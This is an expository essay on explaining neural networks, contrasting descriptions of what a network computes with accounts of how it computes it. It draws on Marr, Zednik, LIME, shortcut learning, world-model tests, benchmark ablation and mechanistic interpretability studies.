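# How-Explanations and What-Explanations of Neural Networks

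## What a neural network does and how it does it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary program's behaviour depends on rules that somebody wrote. Such a network can be explained in two broad ways. A what-explanation describes the function from inputs to outputs that the network computes and how well it performs a task, without describing the internal process. A how-explanation describes the internal states and steps by which the network turns an input into an output.

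The distinction is older than today's networks and goes back, in cognitive science, at least to David Marr (1982), who separated the question of what the human visual system computes from the question of how it does so. The terms vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, contrast "behavioural" with "mechanistic" interpretability. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, writes of what-questions and how-questions.

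### Weights, activations and layers

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 4 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias, a unit computes 2 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, which depends on the input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

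During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. As Zednik points out, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not normally choose the weights' final values.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how one processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". An embedding step turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The layers then revise these vectors based on the preceding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related content if "baseball" came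 earlier. The last step converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

Each token position has its own running vector, and the name for these running vectors is the residual stream. Layers change the stream only by adding to it. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, then Barez and colleagues write the layer's two steps (without a rescaling operation that they omit for simplicity) as:

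h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embeddings plus everything that earlier components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. In large models, its vector can have tens of thousands of entries. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

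Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector for that position and every earlier one. It turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to average another set of vectors, the values. It then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Several heads work in parallel in each layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases and σ is the nonlinear function, so it is a small ordinary network inside the larger one. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

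### Two ways to add

A trained network is a function f from a set of possible inputs to a set of possible outputs, however complex its internals are. For a language model, the input is a text and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token.

Suppose f adds two single digits, so it has 100 possible inputs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. One device stores all 100 answers in a table. Given 7 and 8, it looks up row 7, column 8 and returns 15. Another device uses the procedure that children learn at school. It adds each column, starting from the right, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries a 1 to the next column if the sum exceeds 9. Given 7 and 8, it writes 5, carries the 1 to the tens column, and also returns 15.

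On these inputs, the two devices have the same what-explanation, since both map all 100 pairs of digits to the correct sums. Their how-explanations differ. The table device retrieves the answer in a single step. The carrying device has an intermediate state, the carry, which is either 0 or 1. The tens digit of its answer depends on the carry.

If both are given 13 + 48, the table has no entry for it. The procedure adds 3 and 8, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 1, 4 and the carried 1 to get 6, and returns 61. A table covering all pairs of numbers up to 99 would need 10,000 entries and would still have none for 100 + 1.

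A device that adds 13 and 48 by carrying has to get 3 + 8 from somewhere, and it may well look it up in a stored table of single-digit sums. So finding a table inside a device does not settle how the device adds, since the table could be the whole process or one part of a longer one. Two different processes can also give the same output for every input. A device that starts at 13 and counts up 48 times arrives at 61, and this method agrees with carrying on every pair of whole numbers. No list of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two, though measuring how long each takes might.

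A what-explanation of a real network is usually based on a sample of inputs. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model as a black box, through pairs (x, f(x)) where x comes from a finite test set. The test set can include every possible input for single-digit addition, but only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs for a language model.

### Marr's three levels and Zednik's four questions

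Marr also used the example of addition, as done by a supermarket cash register. He held that one needs to understand the machine at three levels.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds because the rules that people find appropriate for combining prices define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level concerns how numbers are represented and what algorithm works on them. Marr's example is Arabic numerals with carrying. The choices of representation and algorithm depend on each other, and Marr notes that even addition is hard with Roman numerals. The implementational level concerns the physical device. A cash register and a child with a pencil may follow the same carrying algorithm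 in very different materials, and Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe program that two builders implemented in a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. For single digits, the table and the carrying procedure have the same description at the computational level but different ones at the algorithmic level.

Zednik divides this scheme into four questions and applies them to machine learning.

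| Question | Marr's level | Answer for an adding device |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | It maps 7 and 8 to 15, and other pairs to their sums |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Sums correspond to the way prices combine in a shop |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | It adds column by column and keeps a carry |
| Where does this happen? | Implementational | In particular gears or transistors |

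The what-question and the why-question are easy to confuse. Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of a loan. Answering the what-question means stating which value of the system's risk variable follows from which values for income, date of birth and address. Answering the why-question means stating which regularity in the world that mapping follows. A regulator would want to know whether this regularity involves applicants' foreign birthplaces. Zednik also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to sort photographs of friendly and enemy tanks. It sorted them correctly, but by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken in sunshine.

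An explanation at the computational level can account for much of a network's behavior without examining its internals. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from the fact that training rewards these models for predicting the next token. One would therefore expect them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where its frequency should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues (2024) found this effect when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. This explanation accounts for the strange pattern of errors but leaves open which steps the model takes to arrive at 30.

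For the how-question, Zednik offers a formulation precise enough to work with. Let f take an input state to an output state. To say how the system does this, one has to find the mediating states s₁, s₂, … sₙ, and the transitions between them, that connect the input state to the output state. When the carrying procedure adds 13 and 48, s₁ is the units sum, 11. Next comes s₂, a written 1 together with a carried 1, and then s₃, the tens sum, 6. The output is 61. Knowledge of such states also gives a handle on the system. If someone resets the carry in s₂ to 0, the output becomes 51, and this possibility of intervening is why Zednik thinks that how-questions matter most to the people who build and repair systems. (Philosophers of science have said much more about what an account of this kind needs, under the headings of functional analysis and mechanistic explanation.)

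Zednik illustrates the search for mediating states with a study by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018). They used recurrent networks, which take in one symbol at a time and keep a running internal state, to evaluate nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). One strategy is to work out each bracket when it closes, so the intermediate result after the 3 is −1. Another is to drop the brackets, flip signs where necessary and keep a running total, which after the 3 is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both strategies give −1 in the end, so the final answer can't be used to tell which one a network follows. The researchers used secondary networks to read values off the activations after each symbol, and these values fitted the running total better.

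Researchers disagree about where a network's weights belong in Marr's scheme. Ku and colleagues put weights and units at the implementational level, as counterparts of the brain's neurons. Zednik reserves that level for hardware, such as the chips in a self-driving car, while *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) allows it to cover either a physical or a software medium. The disagreement matters little, because a how-explanation normally needs both an algorithm and an account of what in the network realises it, whatever the second is called. If somebody claims that a network adds by carrying, for example, they normally also need to identify what holds the carry, such as a certain group of activations.

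### Why a network with known weights can still be opaque

Anyone with a copy of a network can list all its weights and record every activation while it processes an input. For 7 + 8, the record would include every multiplication from the first token to the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and observes that it is a formal proof that the network f gives output y for input x. A trace exists for every network and every input, but it is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The traces for 7 + 8 and 7 + 9 would be two very long lists of numbers, and someone would still have to work out whether anything in them functions as a carry.

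Explaining how a neural network does what it does is hard for several reasons. Weights interact nonlinearly, and Zednik notes that there is often no way to know in advance whether changing a single weight will transform a system's behaviour or have no noticeable effect. The states that matter also need not correspond to individual numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the individual entries in the stream, so the 512th entry, say, has no special meaning of its own. The stream is also crowded, because all the MLP neurons in earlier layers have to communicate through it. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many of these neurons as the stream has dimensions.

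A neural network can be opaque even when its code is open to inspection. Keller and Eisenmann grant that people understand the hardware of language models very well, and that the software specifies a definite series of matrix multiplications. But that series is the same for every transformer with the same architecture, whether its weights make it add by looking up sums in a table or by carrying digits, so it doesn't show how a particular network adds. The learning algorithm doesn't show this either, because it is the procedure that produced the weights, which is different from the procedure the finished network carries out.

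Zednik borrows a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the elements they could cite to explain what the system does. Weights are elements of a network, but for most people and most purposes, citing them doesn't explain what the network does. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary. A programmer doing this has the complete program from the start but may have no idea how it works.

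The difference between the two kinds of explanation matters for claims that a network knows or understands something. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that such claims depend in part on whether the network works by table look-up or by processing internal representations. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adds that it is difficult to evaluate what linguistic and cognitive capacities language models have as long as nobody knows how they work.

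## What success on a task shows and what it leaves open

Most claims about what language models can do are based on their outputs. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, and report the share it solves. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves 77% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Such a score is the simplest form of what-explanation, and it applies to other problems only if they resemble the ones in the benchmark.

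A controlled behavioural test goes further, because it varies one property of the input and holds the others fixed. Yetman recounts a study of BERT, an early transformer, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). BERT scored well on common tests of natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it relied partly on the rule of thumb that if every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, the second follows. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When the researchers chose sentences for which the rule gives wrong answers, BERT failed. The problem had not shown up on the common tests because the rule usually gives the right answer on them.

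### Surrogate models

Sometimes people want an account of a single output, such as the refusal of a loan. One way to give it is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the complicated one. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the classifier f as a black box. For a text x, it works as follows:

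1. Describe the text by a list of ones, one for each distinct word in it.
2. Make many variants by deleting words at random. In the list z′ for a variant z, a zero marks each deleted word.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
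5. Find the linear function g(z′) = w · z′ that minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all variants, using no more than K words.

The coefficients w are the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives the text "great fun film" a probability of 0.9 of being a positive review. Without "great" the probability is 0.4, without "fun" it is 0.5, and without either it is 0. Deleting "film" never changes the probability. A linear function with coefficients of 0.5 for "great", 0.4 for "fun" and 0 for "film" fits the probabilities for every variant of the text exactly.

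The classifier need not contain these coefficients or add anything up. It might store the eight probabilities in a table or be a transformer with billions of weights. LIME gives the same result either way because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

The surrogate rarely fits a real classifier exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that it match the classifier near the chosen input, and they point out that even this can fail if the classifier is highly nonlinear there. The choice of vocabulary also limits what the surrogate can explain. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and no list of patches can explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole image is sepia. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random sampling adds further uncertainty.

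Tree extraction applies the same idea to a network's behaviour as a whole. Researchers run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to give the same outputs. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) accept that such a tree can approximate the network as closely as one likes, but object that its branches may correspond to nothing inside the network. A tree might identify cats by their pointy ears and agree with the network on every picture, even if the network has no internal state for pointy ears. Someone who wanted to correct how the network classifies cats would then not know what to change.

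### Clever Hans and the horse watermark

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been getting the right answers by watching questioners and stopping when he saw the tiny movements they unknowingly made as the taps reached the right number.

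*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a similar case in machine learning. An older type of image classifier, not a neural network, recognised horses well on a standard benchmark. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had a small tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. A neural network with similar accuracy on horses relied on the animal instead. The benchmark could not distinguish the two systems because its test photographs had the same tags as its training photographs.

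Surrogates can help find such shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. The words with the largest coefficients for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

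In both cases, people discovered what the classifier depended on by changing inputs and watching outputs. Once somebody suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark, a behavioural test can confirm it. But a classifier might depend on any of a great many properties, and a test has to vary the right one. Even then, the test shows only that the output depends on the watermark, not how the classifier detects it.

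### Are language models look-up tables?

Shortcuts affect particular tasks, but a broader suspicion is that language models work only by retrieval. On this hypothesis, training stores pairs of inputs and outputs in the weights as a lookup table, and the model answers by finding a matching entry. The table is "stochastic" because the model may choose at random among several stored continuations.

Yetman finds versions of this hypothesis in the work of several critics. Bender and colleagues (2021), for example, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this could describe either the task or the algorithm. If it describes the task, which is to continue a text using statistics about how words combine, it is true of every language model and does not specify the algorithm. It is a how-explanation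 only if it means that the algorithm draws entries from a table.

If the table hypothesis is true, a model should fail on inputs unlike any it has stored, just as a table of single-digit sums has no entry for 13 + 48. This is hard to test on a model trained on much of the internet, because almost any question might have an answer somewhere in the training data.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) avoided the problem in a colour experiment that Yetman describes. They gave a pre-trained GPT model sixty examples pairing a colour's name with its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Orange, for instance, is (255, 165, 0). All the examples came from a limited part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time.

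Then the researchers rotated the colours, reassigning the codes so that every pair of name and code was wrong by ordinary standards but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. These pairs are very unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data, yet it scored 36%. When the researchers paired names and codes at random, which destroyed the structure, the model scored 13%.

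A score of 36% is low, although the marking was strict and counted "wine" as an error if the expected answer was "dark red". The 23-point gap between the rotated and the random pairs matters more. A table of memorised pairs would not help with either kind of pair, so the gap suggests that the model used the relations between colours. Yetman draws the same conclusion from Othello-GPT, a network that made legal moves in parts of the game missing from its training data.

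Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that retrieval may be approximate. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them and has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it matches the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" to the entry for "kitten" and answers *chaton*. One could still call this retrieval, even though the program has handled a word it had not seen before.

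Yetman answers that a program doing approximate retrieval compares new inputs with stored features of old ones, and that these features are plausibly representations. If so, approximate retrieval is one way of processing representations, not an alternative to it. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it first appears, because a program that matches pairs of letters and one that parses grammar would both count as processing representations, even though they would generalise very differently. Yetman does not deny that language models often memorise, and claims only that they do not always look answers up in a table.

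Even so, Yetman regards success on new inputs as suggestive but not diagnostic. Imagine that Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, which she has never done from there. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. Or she may have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a habit of turning right when lost, which happens to lead to the school in her town. If she comes home without the children, she may still have a perfect map, since roadworks could have blocked every route. So neither success nor failure establishes whether she has a map.

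Similarly, the colour experiment makes an exact table very implausible, because such a table would score near chance on the rotated pairs. But the experiment does not distinguish between the processes that could exploit relations between colours.

### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A network can also succeed on unseen inputs even if what it has learned is surprisingly incoherent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers that give good directions have learned a coherent map. The researchers turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of a starting point, a destination and compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformers received only these sequences, not the true map, which has 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest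 routes after the researchers had randomly altered the lengths of streets, and a third from random walks through the city.

The models all did well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and for pairs of places outside the training set, 97% of the shortest-path transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

However, the share of legal next steps is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

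They therefore devised stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, a system with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two routes lead to different situations, the system should recognize which continuations are possible after one but not the other, which they call distinction. They also tested detours by replacing some of a transformer's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it could still produce a valid route.

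| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Detours at 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path transformer's valid routes from 99% to 69%. This may be partly because its training data contain no needless turns, so a detour creates a situation that was absent from training. That explanation does not apply to the random-walk transformer, which handled detours well but still failed to treat two routes to the same place alike in about half the cases. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, and the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with errors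 added at the transformer's error rate produced a far better map, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

The same tests gave similar results for large language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression, which here means giving the same verdicts after two sets of clues that allow the same seating arrangements.

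In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton then explained them by a law of gravity that also applies to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the true values exactly.

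The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the model's answers followed. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

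They also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the result shows only that the models failed to recognise that Newton's law applied. They may still have known the law.

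In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to choices in the transformer's design. The 2025 study had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens. The tokens' vectors started out random, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

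When a transformer was given 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the forces less well (about 0.9). When a transformer was given only two, they could read the forces better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9). So two transformers trained for the same task appear to solve it differently, one by fitting a curve as Kepler did and the other by computing forces as Newton did. This evidence about the process is provisional, because reading a quantity off a network's activations does not prove that the network uses it. The transformer given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, even though it appears to fit curves, so better prediction does not show that a network has found the deeper law.

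### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

If a model can reach a good score in several ways, the name of a benchmark may be a poor guide to what the score measures. Kim and colleagues examined this for ten benchmarks and three language models with seven or eight billion weights each. They assembled 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability, they estimated which of a model's MLP weights mattered most for answering the questions and set the top 1.024% of them to zero. (Disabling part of a network in this way is known as ablation.) Then they ran the damaged model on the benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

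AIS = (P − P′) / (P − P₀)

P is the original model's score, P′ is the damaged model's score and P₀ is the score from guessing. If a model drops from 70% to 61% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the AIS is 0.09/0.45, or 0.2.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drew on several abilities for every benchmark, and the ability a benchmark was labeled as testing was often not the most important. On GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, quantitative reasoning had an AIS of 0.06, behind recall of facts and understanding how things in a passage are related (both 0.09). On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, deduction scored 0.02, while reasoning about time and about everyday causes each scored 0.03. Effects were much larger for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where understanding relations reached 0.33. A few scores were slightly negative. For example, disabling the weights for factual recall made the model marginally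 better at LogiQA.

Many of these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Zeroing a random 1% of the weights might also lower a model's score by a few points, and a fair comparison would subtract that loss. All the diagnostic questions were multiple-choice, so some of the weights chosen for "deduction" may only help with answering questions in that format. The study gives reason to doubt that a benchmark measures one ability, but its exact rankings of abilities are less reliable.

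### What behavioural evidence does establish

For many purposes, a what-explanation is enough. A company that wants to know how often a model mistranslates a certain type of contract can test it on a large random sample of them. The error rate will hold for other contracts of the same type, whatever happens inside the model. It becomes unreliable when the inputs change, as the shortest-path transformer's error rate did when detours were introduced.

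Behaviour can also refute how-explanations, because each one implies something about what the system will do. The rotated colours count against an exact table, and the compression scores against a single consistent street map. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) build on this in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, which discusses whether language models can serve as models of human thought. A high average match with human answers can hide failure on the few questions where rival theories predict different results, so they advise researchers to design tests around those questions and run simpler systems on them for comparison. In their view, a match between one model and human behaviour shows at most that a proposed mechanism is possible. To find out whether the model has it, they recommend examining its internal representations and disabling its components to see whether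 the behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

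## The parts of a how-explanation

Psychologists call many of the regularities they discover "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form one consonant while hearing another tend to hear something like the one they see. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that an effect can't explain the cases it covers. If someone asks why a listener heard the wrong consonant, citing the McGurk effect only repeats that this happens to people in general. Cummins compares this to the doctors in Molière who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. GPT-4's tendency to count 30 letters more accurately than 29 is also an effect that needs to be explained.

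The view that Cummins opposes comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), who held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature and the starting conditions. A well-known difficulty for this view is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, in ten-billionths of a metre:

λ = 3645.6 n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives about 6562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. It predicts the lines accurately, but nobody thinks it explains why they are there. Defenders of the view that laws explain have looked for a criterion that separates Balmer's formula from laws that do explain, and Cummins suspects there isn't one. In fundamental physics, we can only say how things are. But livers, engines and minds behave regularly because of how they are built, so an explanation of their behavior has to describe their construction.

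Either prediction or explanation is therefore possible without the other. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, someone may know every rule a machine follows but be unable to predict what it will do because they don't know its starting state.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Cummins thinks that psychology mainly has to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Effects are often by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity. Suppose one machine multiplies by the method taught in school and another by repeated addition. The second takes about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the first slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit. Nobody would construct a theory just to explain these timings, but unlike a machine's answers,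 they help show which method it uses. They are not conclusive, because a third machine could calculate how long repeated addition would take and delay its answers to match. Disabling the timer might reveal this, if the machine could still multiply.

To explain the capacity itself, Cummins recommends functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones. Exercising these in an organised way, which one could write down as a program or a flow chart, amounts to exercising the original capacity. A person who works out 27 × 32 on paper needs, among other things, the capacities to multiply 2 by 7 and to add 5 and 1. The person uses the first in working out 27 × 2 = 54, and the second in adding 54 to 810 (27 × 30) to get 864. The person must also do the steps in the right order and put the digits in the right columns.

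Analyzing a capacity into simpler ones explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it. Splitting the capacity to translate a book into the capacities to translate each chapter explains almost nothing. Splitting it into comparing, storing and copying symbols would explain a lot, but the program that combines those operations to produce a translation would have to be far more elaborate.

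The method works best when people can say in advance what the capacity is. That is easy for multiplication but not for chess, where several moves may be intelligent in the same position. Cummins concludes that no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess. The same difficulty arises for a language model that writes letters, since many different letters would be acceptable.

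A functional analysis may also describe a way of doing something that the system does not use. The whole person multiplies 2 by 7, and as far as anyone knows, no part of the person has that capacity. Cummins therefore requires the analysis to end in capacities that one can explain by examining the system itself. Otherwise, there is no reason to think the analysis describes how this system does the task. This matters especially for neural networks, because people can train a network to do something they have no idea how to do themselves, and may have little idea afterwards how the network does it.

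### Tying the steps to real parts

An explanation that meets this requirement is close to what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such an explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation in space and time produces the system's behaviour. A clock depends on this organisation because it doesn't keep time if its gears are in the wrong places, whereas the mass of a heap of sand is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged.

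Craver and Kaplan (2011) proposed a more exact condition, which *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets out. For a model to explain a system, at least some of the model's variables, and the dependencies between them, must correspond to components and causal structure in the system. A model that fails this condition may still describe the system's behaviour well. For example, if someone explains how a network adds numbers by saying that it carries digits, the carry must correspond to something in the network.

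The parts can be large or small. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Likewise, "adds the units" can be one step in an explanation of a network or the subject of a further explanation. Williams and colleagues think the right level depends on what people want the explanation for.

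It is less clear what makes something part of the mechanism for a capacity. On one proposal, a component belongs to the mechanism if changing the component changes the exercise of the capacity, and if exercising the capacity changes the component. Other philosophers reject this proposal as incoherent.

### Constraints from above and below

Budding and Zednik apply similar standards to methods for explaining AI systems. They want explanations to be cognitive models, which are mathematical or computational descriptions of the processes behind a system's behaviour. Such a model has to reproduce that behaviour, which constrains it from above. The system's causal structure also constrains it from below, because the model's parts have to correspond to things inside the system that someone could alter.

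LIME and tree extraction meet only the constraint from above, because their coefficients and branches may correspond to nothing inside the network.

Feature optimisation has the opposite fault. Researchers choose one unit in an image classifier and generate a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. If the picture is full of pointy ears, the unit may well detect pointy ears, and the researchers know where that unit is. But Budding and Zednik object that the network might not use this unit when it labels a photograph "cat". The method also leaves out how units interact, so researchers learn little from it about what the whole network will do, and the generated pictures can be hard to interpret.

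They think work on induction heads comes closer to meeting both constraints. Elhage and colleagues found these attention heads in small transformers while studying in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text it is processing. When a token A occurs again, an induction head attends to the token that followed A the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. This mechanism reproduces some of the behaviour, and the heads are a component that researchers can alter. According to Budding and Zednik, disabling the induction heads in a large language model made its in-context learning significantly worse. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for all of it. In-context learning also includes working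 out a new task from a few examples, which is much harder than completing a repeated name.

Their other example is causal abstraction, in which researchers match the variables of a simple algorithm to states of a network and test the match by changing both. Budding and Zednik are cautious about both approaches because a function may be spread over so many layers that an account of it would be hard to follow, and altering a component to fix one behaviour may damage others.

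Williams and colleagues add that behaviour can suggest which mechanism to look for, as well as help check a finished model. Unusual errors and patterns of breakdown can be clues, much as a multiplier's timings suggest repeated addition.

### Explaining the whole network

An explanation can meet both constraints for one behaviour and leave the rest of the network unexplained. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that such an explanation is not enough when safety is at stake, because people need to anticipate how a system will respond in untested situations.

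Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the most influential part of the picture would pick out the label, but it would not explain why the model relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers examining CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. A tester could also have discovered it by trying labels on objects, as with the horse watermark, but knowing about these neurons gives the tester a reason to try labels.

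Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" explanation, which describes the functional organisation of the whole trained network. They distinguish it from a "global" explanation, the field's term for any information about a model as a whole. A graph of how the output changes on average with one input feature counts as global, but it describes little of how the model works.

The main case is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated artificial pictures to find out what neurons in the first five layers responded to, and sorted the neurons into families. They started from neurons that seemed to detect curves and followed the connections back towards the input. The earliest neurons responded to simple patterns such as edges at particular angles. Later neurons combined these into lines and rough curves, which the curve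 detectors then combined.

To test whether the neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills. The neurons responded to these too. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, following the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did.

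The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt version as a severe test of that description. The rebuilt circuit's similar responses would not be enough by themselves to confirm the description, but the discoverers had also traced the connections in the original.

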